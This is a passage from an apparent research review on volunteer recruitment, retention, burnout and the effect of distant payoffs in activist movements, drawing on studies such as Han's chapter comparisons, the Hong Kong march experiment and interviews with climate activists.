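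Some of that evidence suggests that friends help people follow through. In the petition study, almost a fifth of willing people became unwilling within months, mainly those with little commitment and little support around them. Someone who joins alone after reading about a near-miss with a nuclear weapon may be in the same position once news coverage ends. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans note that networks keep people to their promises, and it is easier to skip a meeting when nobody there will ask where you were. Newcomers without connections can also have a worse time than others at the same event. Stuart and colleagues cite Barr and Drury's research on the 2005 G8 summit protests, which left experienced activists feeling stronger but some less experienced ones feeling cut off from the activist community.

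But a volunteer who came because of a friend may leave when the friend does. Someone who found the group on their own has already shown more initiative than most sympathizers show, and may be harder to discourage.

How people join may matter less than what happens afterwards. McAdam and Paulsen found that past membership in a movement organization predicted later activism only when people had developed a strong activist identity that their social ties reinforced. Both the identity and the ties can develop after someone joins, so a recruit who arrives alone can catch up if she makes friends quickly. If this is right, people recruited by friends should have their clearest advantage in the first months, before the other recruits know anyone. A campaign that gains a hundred members after an alarming headline has little time to introduce them to each other before their alarm wears off.

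## What keeps a new volunteer past the first months?

A newcomer who arrives alone needs a reason to come back before her first enthusiasm fades. A defined task, someone who knows her, or a clear next step can give her one. The physics teacher had all three: a newsletter to write for, an organizer who knew her, and the prospect of becoming editor. If she had sat through three meetings about logistics instead, she could reasonably have concluded that the group was managing without her. Some people who left the climate group Extinction Rebellion never found a role in it.

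*Social Movement Engagement over the Long Haul* (Bunnage, 2014) reviews the research on activist retention and gives a similar list. People tend to stay when the organization accommodates their needs and motives, when the people around them reinforce their attachment to activism, and when the organization succeeds and gives them a sense of power. The evidence is better for personal contact, which researchers have tested in experiments, than for tasks and next steps, which they have mostly studied by comparing whole organizations.

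### Mobilizing and organizing

Some chapters of a national association have crowded meetings while others struggle to fill a committee, and the reason may lie more in the town than in what the chapter does. To separate these explanations, the political scientist Hahrie Han compared pairs of chapters from two national organizations working on health and the environment. The chapters in each pair worked on the same issue, served similar communities and drew similar members, but one got its members to do far more. Han explained the comparison, which became the book *How Organizations Develop Activists*, in an interview with Good Authority, a political science website.

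Han found three ways of working. "Lone wolves" try to gain influence through information, such as legal briefs and comments on proposed rules, and hardly need members. Mobilizers want as many people as possible to act, so they ask for small, one-off actions. Organizers also want people to act, but spend time teaching them to take on more and eventually to lead others.

Suppose a disarmament campaign wants 500 letters to members of parliament by Friday. A mobilizer would email everyone on the mailing list a letter to sign. An organizer would ask one volunteer, a teacher, to persuade five colleagues to write, show her how to raise the subject, and call afterward to hear how it went. The mobilizer would probably get more letters, but the teacher would have learned to recruit people and would expect another call.

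The most active chapters both gathered signatures and trained people, but Han was surprised by how hard they found it to keep up the training. Volunteers once spent weeks on the street collecting 1,000 signatures. A chapter can now collect that many in hours with a well-aimed email, so a busy one can easily put off the slower work of training people.

Matching the chapters rules out the most obvious alternative explanations, but it doesn't prove that training caused the difference. A chapter with keen members has more people worth training, and a gifted chair might both attract volunteers and train them. An active chapter also doesn't necessarily have a high retention rate, since it may recruit people faster than it loses them.

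### The snowflake

Barack Obama's presidential campaigns combined mobilizing and organizing on a very large scale. Elizabeth McKenna and Han describe how in their book *Groundbreakers*. The campaign arranged its volunteers in what organizers call a snowflake, after the shape it makes on paper: one person in the middle has links to several others, each of whom has links to several more. A branch grew roughly like this:

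1. A paid organizer met a promising volunteer one to one, and asked why she cared about the election and what she might be willing to do.
2. The organizer gave her a trial task, such as inviting neighbors to a meeting at her house or running an evening of phone calls.
3. If that went well, she became the leader of a neighborhood team.
4. She found people for the team's other jobs, such as running the phone calls, the door-knocking or the data entry.
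5. They trained and looked after the volunteers who came for a shift, and watched for anyone who might be ready for a trial task of their own.

A newcomer to such a team gets a specific job, a person responsible for her, and a clear next step. The structure also limits the damage when somebody leaves. If one organizer supports fifty volunteers and resigns, all fifty lose their contact. When a leader in a snowflake leaves, only the volunteers on that leader's branch lose theirs, and others on the team already know them.

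Han told Good Authority that 30,000 volunteers led 10,000 of these teams in 2012, and that the teams brought in 2.2 million volunteers, or about 73 per leader on average. Few leaders could get to know that many people well during a campaign, so the one-to-one attention presumably went mostly to those who looked like future leaders. Many of the rest may have come for only a shift or two.

The 2.2 million figure counts people who took part and gives little indication of how many came back. Obama's volunteers also knew when their work would end. A campaign against nuclear war has no such date, so its organizers have to find next steps for people year after year.

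### What a personal approach does

In three field experiments with a group campaigning for health care reform, Han (2016, *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism*) tested whether people do more for an organization that treats them as people it knows.

*Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes the first experiment, in which Han randomly divided the organization's 3,750 members into three groups and emailed them a request to sign a pledge. One group received a standard appeal, and 3.7 percent signed. The second received the same appeal with a paragraph thanking them for sharing their views in the past, and 8.9 percent signed. The third group's email repeated what each person had written in an earlier survey, and 11.0 percent signed. If the groups were equal in size, about 46, 111 and 138 people signed. The difference between the last two groups is small enough to be chance,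 so mentioning a shared past may account for most of the increase.

The second experiment most closely resembles onboarding. The organization emailed new members, asking them to get three other people to sign a petition. According to the Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on How Relationships Improve Mobilisation*, members were three times as likely to recruit others if the email mentioned that they had just joined.

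In the third study, callers phoned people who had been to one event to invite them to the next. In some of the calls, they first asked what the person had thought of the event and how the organization could improve it. These longer calls at least tripled attendance, though the two summaries disagree about the numbers. Magee gives attendance as 1.4 percent after the ordinary call and 11.0 percent after the longer one, while the Commons Library gives 12.5 and 42 percent. One pair may cover everyone on the call list and the other only those who picked up the phone.

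Telling a personal story can also help. In an experiment that Han published in 2009, four research assistants stopped 166 pedestrians and asked them to support a clean-water campaign. Of the pedestrians who heard only facts about pollution, 49 percent donated, compared with 68 percent of those who also heard a story about a lake the assistant had swum in as a child.

The Commons Library's summary calls the paper "a bit smutty," because a group could use these methods to raise its response rates without forming any relationships. That is a fair worry about the emails, since software can paste a member's survey answer into an automated message. A newcomer who comes to a meeting because an email seemed personal may be disappointed to find that nobody there knows her. The phone calls are harder to fake, and any group with a list of last week's newcomers could make them.

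### Friends at work

A group can give people a defined task and plenty of company and still lose most of them. Fisher and McInerney (2005), in *Civic Engagement and the Canvass*, followed young people who spent the summer of 2003 going door to door for one of the largest canvassing organizations in the United States, which raised money and signed up members for environmental, consumer and human rights groups. The researchers interviewed 115 canvassers at six randomly chosen offices and spoke to two-thirds of them again the following year. The canvassers, whose average age was 22, were employees, so wages and fundraising quotas affected who stayed.

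The canvassers' work was very clearly defined. Recruits trained for a few hours and then went out with a route to cover and a sum to raise. The office held pizza nights and expected everyone to come. Many canvassers knew almost nobody when they started but soon made friends with nearly the whole office. One in Portland had wanted to earn $1,500 for a computer and a bed. He had enough after two paychecks, but he stayed because he found the other canvassers inspiring.

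Even so, most recruits did not last a week, and many left on the first day. Another Portland canvasser counted 19 trainees on arriving. Three weeks later only two remained, and one of them had just quit. The offices dismissed anyone who raised too little in the first few days, so some of this turnover was involuntary. Much of the rest depended on politics, and people whose views matched those they saw in the organization were the most likely to stay. Moderates who had come mainly for the money tended to find the organization too radical to be worth the low pay, and some anarchists disliked its focus on fundraising.

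Friendship can't do much to prevent the earliest losses, because someone who quits on the first day has had no time to make friends. A realistic description of the job might do more. Office friendships also had a drawback. Pizza nights after a long day of canvassing took up time that canvassers might have spent with partners and family, and some reported that those relationships suffered.

In Fisher and McInerney's study of canvassers, more than 65 percent of those interviewed in 2003 said they were interested in canvassing again the next summer. A year later only a small percentage still worked for the canvass, although as a group they remained much more politically active than other young Americans. Some of those who left had therefore probably moved to other political activity. But the canvassers were unusually interested in politics when they joined, so the comparison does not show that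 canvassing made them active.

### Who brings the newcomer in

The canvassers made their friends through the job, but a volunteer's ties to other people often begin years before she joins. Passy's *Socialization, Connection, and the Structure/Agency Gap* distinguishes three functions of these ties. Families, churches and political circles lead people to care about an issue. Later, someone connects them to an organization working on it. Conversations with that person then shape what they expect, including whether their own contribution would make a difference.

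Passy surveyed 646 randomly selected members of the Bern Declaration, a Swiss organization concerned with development aid, and collected the life histories of 11. François, a regular activist, had learned to care about poor countries at Christian summer camps. He knew very little about the organization when Charles, a friend from the camps, recruited him. Pasqualine only paid her dues, and did so because her little brother had asked her to.

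The survey showed the same pattern. Members recruited by a regular activist were more involved than others, and this link was stronger than for any other tie Passy measured. Those recruited by a close friend were also more involved. Recruitment by an acquaintance made no difference, and those recruited by relatives were, if anything, slightly less involved. An active member can show a newcomer what there is to do and why it matters, which a relative who only pays dues cannot do. A group might therefore benefit from introducing newcomers to its busiest volunteers, if those volunteers have the time.

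Passy measured how active members were, but a very active newcomer may still leave early. In *What Happens if You Think Nothing Happens*, Damm (2025) comes closer to measuring retention by studying an activist collective before and after its campaign stalled. The collective shrank, but people were more likely to stay if they had more close ties within it or belonged to an affinity group, a small circle of activists who trust one another and act together. The number of connections between affinity groups did not fall.

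### Do friends keep people, or do people who stay make friends?

A sociable person makes friends easily and may also enjoy meetings more, whoever is there. If so, volunteers with friends will stay longer even if the friendships have no effect. Here is an invented group of 100 newcomers in which friendship makes no difference at all:

| Newcomers | How many make friends | How many stay a year |
|---|---|---|
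| 50 sociable people | 40 | 60 percent, with or without friends |
| 50 reserved people | 10 | 20 percent, with or without friends |

Of the 50 volunteers who make friends, 26 (52 percent) stay, 24 of them sociable and 2 reserved. Of the 50 who don't, 14 (28 percent) stay. An organizer would conclude from these figures that friendship nearly doubles retention, and might spend her evenings arranging potluck suppers that don't improve it.

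Comparing sociable people only with one another would keep sociability from distorting the results, but sociability is hard to measure, and keenness could distort them in the same way. Long-serving volunteers have also had more time to make friends, so a survey of current members will find that they have more of them. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting friendships first and checking later who has left.

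Shepherd, Roskill and colleagues (2025) studied a labor campaign at Walmart in which organizers decided whom to approach partly by how they thought workers were connected. If organizers in other movements do this too, well-connected recruits may get more calls and better volunteer roles, and researchers may credit friends with keeping recruits involved when the organizers' attention did.

Interviews with committed activists don't help much in explaining why new volunteers stay. Rao (2021), in *Communities Change When Individuals Change*, interviewed 21 activists in Chicago and concluded that shared identity, ideology and community sustained them. But all 21 were still active, and people who left might have described an equally warm community.

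Passy and Monsch (2012), in *Do Social Networks Really Matter in Contentious Politics?*, think that scholars have overestimated the importance of networks. They cite McAdam's finding that a third of Freedom Summer's volunteers did not belong to supportive networks, and critics who call the argument for networks circular because nearly everybody has ties to somebody. But they also cite several studies in which people with close ties to other activists were less likely to leave. Sociable people may be more likely both to form such ties and to stay, so the true effect of friends may be smaller than it looks, but this doesn't show that there is no effect.

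### Marching with company

Researchers can address the objection by randomly assigning who gets company. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, did this with Hong Kong's annual July 1 pro-democracy marches. In June 2017, they surveyed students at a Hong Kong university and offered a random 45 percent of them 350 Hong Kong dollars to help estimate the crowd size at that year's march. The task took five minutes, but students had to be at the march to do it. Another 20 percent received a similar offer to estimate crowds at metro stations the following weekend, so that the researchers could check whether the money itself had any effect. The remaining 35 percent received no offer.

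The researchers also sorted the students into 98 groups, mostly made up of people taking the same subject in the same year. In some groups, nobody or only one person received the march offer, while in others half or three-quarters of the participants did. The final analysis covered the 849 students who completed every survey.

In 2017, 1.2 percent of the students who were not offered money to attend a march went. The offer raised attendance by about 11 percentage points, and the number of others in a student's group who received it made little difference. A year later, with no payment on offer, 2.5 percent of the students who had not received the 2017 offer marched, and those who had received it were still 5 percentage points more likely to go. From these figures, Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that attending the first march because of the offer made a student about 47 percentage points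 more likely to attend the second.

This lasting effect depended on company:

| Participants in the student's group who received the 2017 offer | Effect of the offer on marching in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Only that student | 3 points lower |
| Half | 3 points higher |
| Three-quarters | 8 points higher |

Sociable students were as likely as anyone else to get the offer, so sociability can't explain these differences. Students without an offer were no more likely to march in 2018 if many people in their group had received one, so having a friend who had marched was apparently not enough unless they had marched themselves.

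Students who received the offer along with many others were more likely to report new or closer friendships with politically active people. They were also by far the most likely to follow through on a plan to march, and more than 40 percent of those who meant to go in 2018 did. Their political opinions did not change in a way that would explain the result. The finding fits the Dutch petition study, in which willing people more often failed to sign if they knew nobody who had signed.

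However, the evidence on friendship is only suggestive. Marching rose most in the groups where three-quarters of people had received the offer, but friendships rose at least as much in the groups where half had received it. The researchers also measured friendships after the 2018 march, so some may have formed because of it.

The numbers are small too. About 38 of the 849 students marched in 2018, and no more than about 20 had been the only one in their group with an offer. The difference between groups where half the students had an offer and groups where three-quarters did could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that going with others can matter a year later, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

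### From the second meeting to the second year

These experiments show that how a group treats people can affect whether they take the next step, even among similar people. However, they measured whether people signed something, recruited a friend, or attended one more meeting or march. Bursztyn and colleagues measured their result a year later, but a student could attend both marches and do nothing for the movement in between. None of the experiments followed people who had agreed to do a job every week.

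This leaves a wide range of possible effects on retention. If the Commons Library's attendance figures held for the 300 first-time attendees in the earlier worked example, 12.5 percent, or about 38 people, would come to a second meeting after an ordinary call, and 42 percent, or 126 people, would come after the longer call. If a tenth of those remaining in each group then left each month, 12 people from the first group and 40 from the second would remain 11 months later.

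But the extra 88 or so people might be less committed, since they would have stayed home after an ordinary call. If 30 percent of them leave each month, fewer than two remain after 11 months, and the group has 14 volunteers instead of 12. An organizer at the second meeting would count 126 people in both cases.

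## Why do committed volunteers burn out or drift away?

Volunteers who stay beyond the first year often end up doing the most work, and some leave because it exhausts them. Others still have energy, but a new job, a baby or a move gradually takes them away from the group. An organizer sees the same missed meetings in both cases. A month's rest might bring back the exhausted volunteer but do little for the new parent, who may need a meeting she can join from home.

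### What burnout is

Research on burnout began with doctors, teachers, social workers and others whose job is to help people. The psychologist Christina Maslach described three dimensions of burnout: exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of inefficacy. Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka (2025), in *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria*, found much the same symptoms in campaigners. If the physics teacher had all three, she would still be tired after a free weekend. She might also resent the people she writes the newsletter for and believe her writing makes no difference.

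Studies of activists often count people as burned out only if long-term stress from activism has forced them to cut back or stop, at least for a time. This makes it hard to learn how often exhaustion drives people away, because exhausted volunteers who carry on aren't counted. Lord and colleagues cite an estimate that burnout affects 50 to 60 percent of activists, but under this definition that could include both people who took a month off and people who left for good.

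### The culture of martyrdom

Cher Chen and Paul Gorski interviewed 22 American activists from many different movements for *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists* (2015). They traced much of the burnout to how movements treat their own members, and one participant spoke of a "culture of martyrdom." In such a culture, people earn respect by giving things up, so a volunteer who rests seems to be letting the others down. Chen and Gorski also interviewed 14 education activists. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, these activists felt guilty about taking time for themselves or even talking about burnout. Activists of color also said that racism inside the movement had hastened their burnout.

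Gorski found three kinds of causes of burnout among 17 American animal rights activists: their own motivation and psychology, the culture of their organizations, and infighting and marginalization within the movement. *No One's Paying Me To Cry*, Faunalytics' summary of the study for animal advocates, describes groups that discouraged sick leave on the grounds that the animals were going through worse. A group that campaigns against human extinction could use the same argument to discourage volunteers from taking almost any time off.

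The five Austrian climate activists whom Lord and colleagues interviewed had felt this kind of pressure. Hazel (all names are pseudonyms) remembered friends bragging about how much they worked, and thought climate activism was especially stressful because the changes it demands should have happened 30 years ago. All five had needed to stop or cut back sharply. But they were far more involved than most volunteers. Many had been arrested repeatedly, and others had worked the equivalent of a full-time job unpaid or lived in protest camps for long periods.

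Researchers disagree about what makes some people more vulnerable to burnout. Chen and Gorski list a deep sensitivity to injustice among the causes. Lord and colleagues doubt that sensitivity is a cause, since Maslach counts emotional detachment as a symptom of burnout. They think people burn out because they fail to keep some distance from the work. A group that accepts their view would teach volunteers to set limits, such as stopping at nine in the evening, but would have no reason to prefer recruits who care less.

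Most of these studies sampled people who had already burned out, so they can describe burnout but not measure how common it is. Studies of broader groups of activists have had mixed results. In *The Mental Health Effects of Student Activism* (Conner, Crawford and Galioto, 2021), 60 percent of the 42 American student activists interviewed said that activism had harmed their psychological well-being. But in *Burnout and Belonging* (Conner, Greytak and colleagues, 2023), the 636 people surveyed from an American Civil Liberties Union youth program generally reported more benefits from activism than drawbacks.

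### Do burned-out volunteers leave?

Gorski has interviewed more than a hundred activists since the 2015 study. According to VICE's *When Dismantling Power Dismantles You Instead*, roughly half of those who reported burnout had left their movements for good rather than taking a break. This suggests that burnout often ends with people leaving permanently, but it does not show whether those who leave are more burned out than those who stay.

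In 2022, Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues interviewed 18 current and 17 former volunteers, aged 18 to 33, from three climate organizations in California for *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?* (2026). Fourteen of the current volunteers named burnout or overwork as an obstacle to staying, compared with nine of the former ones. If burnout were the main difference between those who left and those who stayed, the former volunteers should have named it more often.

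The numbers are small, so the difference could be chance. It may also arise because people who stay inherit the work of people who leave. One current volunteer said that when others' commitment wavers, the most involved have to take on more and burn out. Five current volunteers, but only one former volunteer, mentioned other people dropping out as an obstacle. Attrition may therefore contribute to burnout as well as result from it.

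### Exhaustion under repression

Activists in dangerous places face pressures that most volunteers don't. *Exhaustion, Adversity, and Repression* (Peña, Meier and Nah, 2023) analyzes interviews with 133 human rights activists in Colombia, Kenya and Indonesia, all of whom had experienced risk, threats or attacks in the previous five years. It uses the term "emotional attrition" for the way such pressures wear a person down. Activists constantly have to manage fear, grief and anger, and if this becomes too much, they may become exhausted and then withdraw partly or completely.

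The researchers classified 24 of the 133 participants as having high emotional attrition, 48 as medium and 61 as low. In the high group, 54 percent had experienced direct attacks, compared with 39 percent of all participants. But 80 percent of all participants had experienced harassment, and nearly half of the sample still showed low attrition. More than half of the high group linked their anxiety to family pressures and worries about their relatives. Some described breakups and forced separations, and a Colombian woman said the only time she had felt unable to fight back was when her daughter was threatened.

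Thirteen of the 24 activists had taken a short break or reduced their activities, and four had considered quitting. None had left activism completely, because the original project recruited only active people. Peña and colleagues can therefore show how activists cope by partly withdrawing, but not how many eventually quit.

Several of these findings plausibly apply to someone who edits a disarmament newsletter in a democracy, though the fear of violence and surveillance does not. Unpaid activists with insecure jobs found it harder to cope, and people who worked for years without visible results came to feel hopeless. Guilt about resting is the finding most likely to apply, because researchers have found it in such different settings. Nah's *Navigating mental and emotional wellbeing in risky forms of human rights activism* drew on 407 activists in five countries and found that norms of bravery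 and sacrifice made self-care feel self-indulgent, much as the American education activists had described.

Exhaustion can also change how people judge their chances. The most exhausted activists in the three countries were especially likely to mention distrust of the state and unpunished crimes. Peña and colleagues point out that this would be expected if exhaustion makes people see their whole environment more negatively. When a tired volunteer leaves a lawful campaign because it is "hopeless," burnout may likewise be causing her pessimism, and an organizer who responds with evidence of progress may be addressing the wrong problem.

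### When the rest of life changes

Most volunteers' lives get busier between 20 and 40. *What are the factors that lead to the disengagement in activism* (Silver, 2018), a dissertation based on existing research, lists education, marriage and employment among the pressures that reduce "biographical availability", Doug McAdam's term for freedom from personal commitments that limit activism. One former volunteer in California no longer had the time or energy after taking a forty-hour-a-week job, and another left when her father got cancer.

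Lack of time does not fully explain who leaves, however. Twelve of the 17 former volunteers in California named competing responsibilities as an obstacle, but so did 11 of the 18 who had stayed. Something must help some people keep volunteering alongside a job, a degree or a family.

Florence Passy and Marco Giugni argued in 2000 that people remain active when they belong to social networks relevant to the cause and see a meaningful connection between their activism and their other "life-spheres," such as work, family and friendships. When these connections weaken, they argued, activism starts to feel like a separate hobby and becomes easy to give up. Their evidence came from life-history interviews with committed members of a Swiss solidarity organization and with people who had left it.

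Suppose two physics teachers in the disarmament group have babies in the same month and lose the same number of free evenings. One teaches a unit on the history of the bomb, met her partner on a march and sees other members at weekends, so leaving the group would affect her job, her marriage and her friendships. The other has moved to a school where nobody discusses politics, and her closest friends in the group have left town. Passy and Giugni would expect the second teacher to be more likely to leave.

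Studies of people who persist suggest the same thing. Driscoll (2020) interviewed long-term environmental activists who had shaped their careers and sense of purpose around the environment. The dissertation *A Labor of Love*, based on 37 interviews and three years of observation, uses "transengagement" to describe how activists change careers or places of activism to keep going.

These careers may keep people involved for a more practical reason, though. A campaigner who takes a job at an environmental charity is paid to spend forty hours a week on the cause, whatever it means to her. Hindsight is also a problem, since someone who left ten years ago may remember her activism as detached from the rest of her life partly because it is detached now.

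The Austrian interviews suggest that activism can overlap too much with the rest of a volunteer's life. Sunny said, "my free time is my activism," and had almost no hobbies. Rose's friendships, plans and daily routine all depended on a protest camp, so she lost them all at once when the authorities evicted it. Her activism had replaced most of the rest of her life, while the first teacher's connects a job, a marriage and friendships that would survive without it. Passy and Giugni's argument supports connections like the teacher's, but it doesn't give groups a reason to want volunteers who have nothing else in their lives.

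### Do the usual remedies work?

Organizers commonly recommend breaks, limits on workload, regular check-ins and shared leadership. The evidence that these help in advocacy groups comes from personal accounts. The California interviews at least allow a comparison between people who stayed and people who left, but the researchers asked what had helped and did not test any remedy.

| Reason given for staying involved | Current volunteers (of 18) | Former volunteers (of 17) |
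|---|---|---|
| Setting clear limits | 7 | 6 |
| Taking a week or more off | 2 | 6 |
| Self-care | 2 | 7 |
| Training or mentoring by other members | 10 | 2 |

People who eventually left were more likely to mention breaks and self-care than people who stayed. They may have needed more rest to begin with, so this doesn't show that rest is harmful. Among the things that people who stayed mentioned more often, training and mentoring showed the largest difference. But the researchers recorded 61 reasons and obstacles among only 35 people, so one difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

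Breaks can fail because the job is the same when the volunteer returns. Beppo, another of the Austrians, came back from a vacation feeling better, worked one full day of meetings and emails, and was exhausted again by evening. The next day he decided to stop. A break can also cut people off from their friends. Rose wanted to return to weekly meetings because she missed everyone, even though she knew the meetings stressed her.

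Some volunteers struggle to limit their own workload. Sunny usually realized only afterwards that she had done too much. Hazel's colleagues offered to take over some tasks, but Hazel, who had come to define themselves entirely by the work, refused. One former volunteer in California who burned out had led two teams. A group could set limits itself, for example by letting each person lead only one team, but it would then have to drop some projects or find more people to avoid moving the work to somebody else.

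A check-in gives a volunteer the chance to say that she has too much to do. The Californian whose father had cancer was able to say so, and she described colleagues who were understanding and reduced her workload. She still left, because a lighter load could not solve a family crisis. But when a volunteer leaves on good terms, the group may find it easier to invite her back.

Sharing leadership can even make it easier for leaders to leave. Beppo stayed for some time despite doubts about the movement's confrontational tactics, because nobody else could do his job. Once several people on his team did it well, he felt free to go. Organizers who judge shared leadership by how long each leader stays might conclude that it failed here, although the team could manage without him.

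Recent controlled research has studied other groups of people. *Burnout, Compassion Fatigue, and Compassion Satisfaction Interventions via Mobile Applications* (2025) covers 14 studies of phone apps, 11 of them randomized trials, and all the participants worked in health care or other helping professions. *Academic burnout and coping strategies in healthcare students* (2025) reports that mindfulness training reduced burnout among health care students in two studies and had no effect in a third. Lord and colleagues report that Gorski found mental health benefits from mindfulness among activists but still called on movement leaders to change the culture.

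Results from paid staff may not fully apply to volunteers, who can leave without losing a salary. Even among emergency workers, studies comparing the two groups have had mixed results. *Drivers, processes, and outcomes related to burnout and moral injury* (2026) cites one study in which volunteers were more emotionally exhausted than paid staff and two in which volunteers had less burnout.

Most of the trials also test something a person does alone, whereas the activists' complaints are largely about how their groups divide the work. Chamberlain (2020) argues that self-care works best when human rights organizations build it into the way they operate. Extinction Rebellion has tried something similar with its "regenerative" practices. Researchers could test the idea through random assignment, as Caleshu, Campion and colleagues (2026) did in *The Effects of Mindfulness Meditation on Burnout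 in Clinical Genetic Counselors*, which compared mindfulness, another form of meditation and no meditation. For example, a campaign with many chapters could randomly choose some to limit leadership terms, then count who was still active a year later.

### Is some turnover healthy?

Organizers may not want to keep everyone. A tired chair who stays on for years may block someone with more energy, and a member who no longer believes in the strategy may spend meetings arguing against it. In the California study, nine of the 17 former volunteers disagreed with their organization's strategy, compared with three of the 18 current ones. Some of those who disagreed might do more good in a new group that works the way they prefer.

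Some former volunteers took their skills elsewhere. One felt more confident organizing in a union after working in the climate movement. Another saw both labor organizing and teaching as ways to keep working on climate change, so leaving was closer to changing roles than to giving up the cause. People who leave can therefore remain useful to a cause, though these cases don't show that the groups they left were better off without them.

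Turnover can harm movements because, as Lord and colleagues note, they often depend on a few long-standing activists in critical roles. Losing one of them can also make the next loss more likely. Suppose 20 volunteers share 100 hours of work a week, or five hours each. If five leave, nobody replaces them and the group keeps all its projects, the other 15 must each work 6 hours and 40 minutes. If that drives out five more, the last ten must work ten hours each, twice what they signed up for.

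New volunteers can prevent this only if they learn the jobs in time. Beppo's team could lose an experienced member without much trouble because several others already knew his work. If he had left when he first began to doubt the tactics, nobody could have taken over.

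## Does a distant or uncertain payoff make volunteers leave?

A volunteer who has time, energy and friends in the group may still leave because she doubts that the work is achieving anything. Many people expect this to be common in campaigns to prevent catastrophes, because the payoff seems remote. A payoff can seem remote for different reasons, and each needs a different response from the group.

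| What may discourage volunteers | Example | What a group might try |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is far off | A flood that scientists expect in 2090 | Pointing to damage that is already happening |
| Success is far off | A treaty that takes 30 years to negotiate | Setting goals it can reach sooner |
| The danger is hard to picture | An accident of a kind that has never happened | Describing it in concrete detail |
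| Progress gives no feedback | A war that campaigners help to prevent | Looking for signs of influence along the way |

These problems don't always occur together. People who spend 30 years restoring a canal can see each new stretch of water long before they finish. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years may still have no idea whether her campaign is reducing the risk.

Volunteers get especially little feedback when they are trying to prevent something rare. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year and a disarmament campaign cuts it to 0.5 percent, a major achievement. The chance of getting through 20 years without a nuclear war is then about 82 percent without the campaign (0.99²⁰) and about 90 percent with it (0.995²⁰). The physics teacher will most likely see no nuclear war in that time either way, so she can learn very little from its absence about whether her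 newsletter was worth writing.

### A condition for staying

The following condition is only an illustration, but it shows where delay enters a volunteer's decision. She stays as long as

perceived influence × value × discount factor^years + social reward + moral reward ≥ cost

Perceived influence is how much a volunteer thinks her own work raises the chance of success, and value is how much success matters to her. With a discount factor of 0.9, each year of waiting takes a tenth off what success is worth to her now, either because she is impatient or she doubts it will ever come. The social reward is company, the moral reward is the satisfaction of acting on her convictions, and the cost is her time, money and strain.

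Success two years away is worth 81 percent of what it would be worth now (0.9²), and success 20 years away is worth 12 percent (0.9²⁰). Suppose a year of volunteering is a 10-point burden for the teacher, so she stays only if the benefits exceed 10 points. Her influence on the result would be worth 10 points if success came at once, and her friends and convictions together are worth another 5. With a two-year wait, she gets 8.1 + 5 = 13.1 points and stays. With a 20-year wait, she gets 1.2 + 5 = 6.2 points and leaves. If her friends and convictions were worth 9 points instead of 5, she would get 10.2 points and stay despite the 20-year wait.

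Lengthening the wait from two years to 20 takes away about 7 points, but lengthening it further to 40 takes away only about one more. Someone who joins a campaign knowing that it will take decades may therefore not mind much if it takes even longer.

### One person's influence is tiny at any distance

The example probably overstates the teacher's influence. Olson's free-rider argument depends on each person having little effect on the result. Suppose 1,000 volunteers working for a year raise the chance of a disarmament treaty by one percentage point. The teacher's share of that increase is one chance in 100,000. If the treaty is worth 10,000 points to her, her year's work is worth a tenth of a point, and she gives up 10 points to do it. Delay can remove at most that tenth of a point. On this calculation, she would have no reason to volunteer even if the treaty were due next week.

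Olson's argument is weaker for people who care about everyone a catastrophe would kill. If the teacher values the treaty at a million points because she counts millions of other lives, a one in 100,000 chance is worth 10 points to her, and she is back in the first example. But she then has less reason to discount the future, since saving a life in 20 years matters as much as saving one now. She would mainly discount for the chance that success never comes.

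For most volunteers, then, delay probably has its effect by weakening their belief in the group. The teacher can think "we can win this" while knowing that her own contribution is negligible. But if success keeps getting further away, she may start to doubt that the group can win at all.

Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, combined 182 results from earlier research on protest. People were more likely to act when they believed more strongly in their group's power, felt a stronger sense of injustice or identified more with the group. All three effects were medium-sized. However, believing in the group's power may lead people to act without keeping them active for years.

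The interviews with climate volunteers in California address retention more directly. Castiglione and colleagues report that 94 percent of current volunteers and 53 percent of former ones gave reasons for staying that fell under collective efficacy. This was the largest gap among the nine factors they compared, though it narrowly missed statistical significance after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Ten of the 17 former volunteers (59 percent) named a general belief in collective action, which is only one of the reasons in that category, so the category's total for former volunteers should be at least 59 percent.

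Six former volunteers but only one current volunteer named a lack of hope, or a feeling that climate breakdown would happen whatever they did, as an obstacle. Four former volunteers and one current one had lost faith in the movement's ability to make a difference. However, four current volunteers and only one former volunteer named losing campaigns as an obstacle. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that whether volunteers leave may depend more on what they conclude from a defeat than on the defeat itself.

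### Do activists respond to their expected influence?

If activists reasoned as Olson supposed, they would do less when they learned that others were doing more. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2023), in *Political Activists as Free Riders*, tested this with canvassers for a major European party during a national election. In a party survey, the researchers told a random selection of canvassers how many of their peers intended to canvass. Those who had underestimated this number then planned to canvass less themselves, and did so. Another survey of party supporters suggested that free riding was an important reason, though people's motives varied widely.

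The same four researchers got a more mixed result with protests. For *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, they recruited 1,464 supporters of a left-leaning and a right-leaning movement before two sets of rival demonstrations in Germany, and gave them low or high turnout estimates. Expecting a larger crowd on their own side made supporters of the left-leaning movement more willing to go and supporters of the right-leaning movement less willing. The expected size of the opposing crowd made no difference to either group.

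So activists respond to news about their influence, but not all in the same way. This is possibly because canvassers divide a fixed number of doors, so each extra person leaves less for the others to do, whereas a large demonstration is more impressive and often more enjoyable than a small one. In the staying condition, a growing group reduces each member's influence but raises the chance that the group succeeds. An organizer who announces that membership has doubled could therefore encourage some volunteers and convince others that they aren't needed. She might avoid discouraging the second group by listing the unfilled jobs in the same message.

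These experiments concerned imminent elections and protests. They show that expected influence matters to activists, but they don't test what happens when the result is years away.

### Six weeks of protest in Israel

The most direct evidence on waiting comes from a year-long protest calling on Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to resign. Cohen-Eick, Shuman and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go? Motives and Barriers*, followed protesters for six weeks. Those who expected change to come sooner were more likely to keep taking part, as were those who felt less emotionally exhausted and those who felt they had put in more effort.

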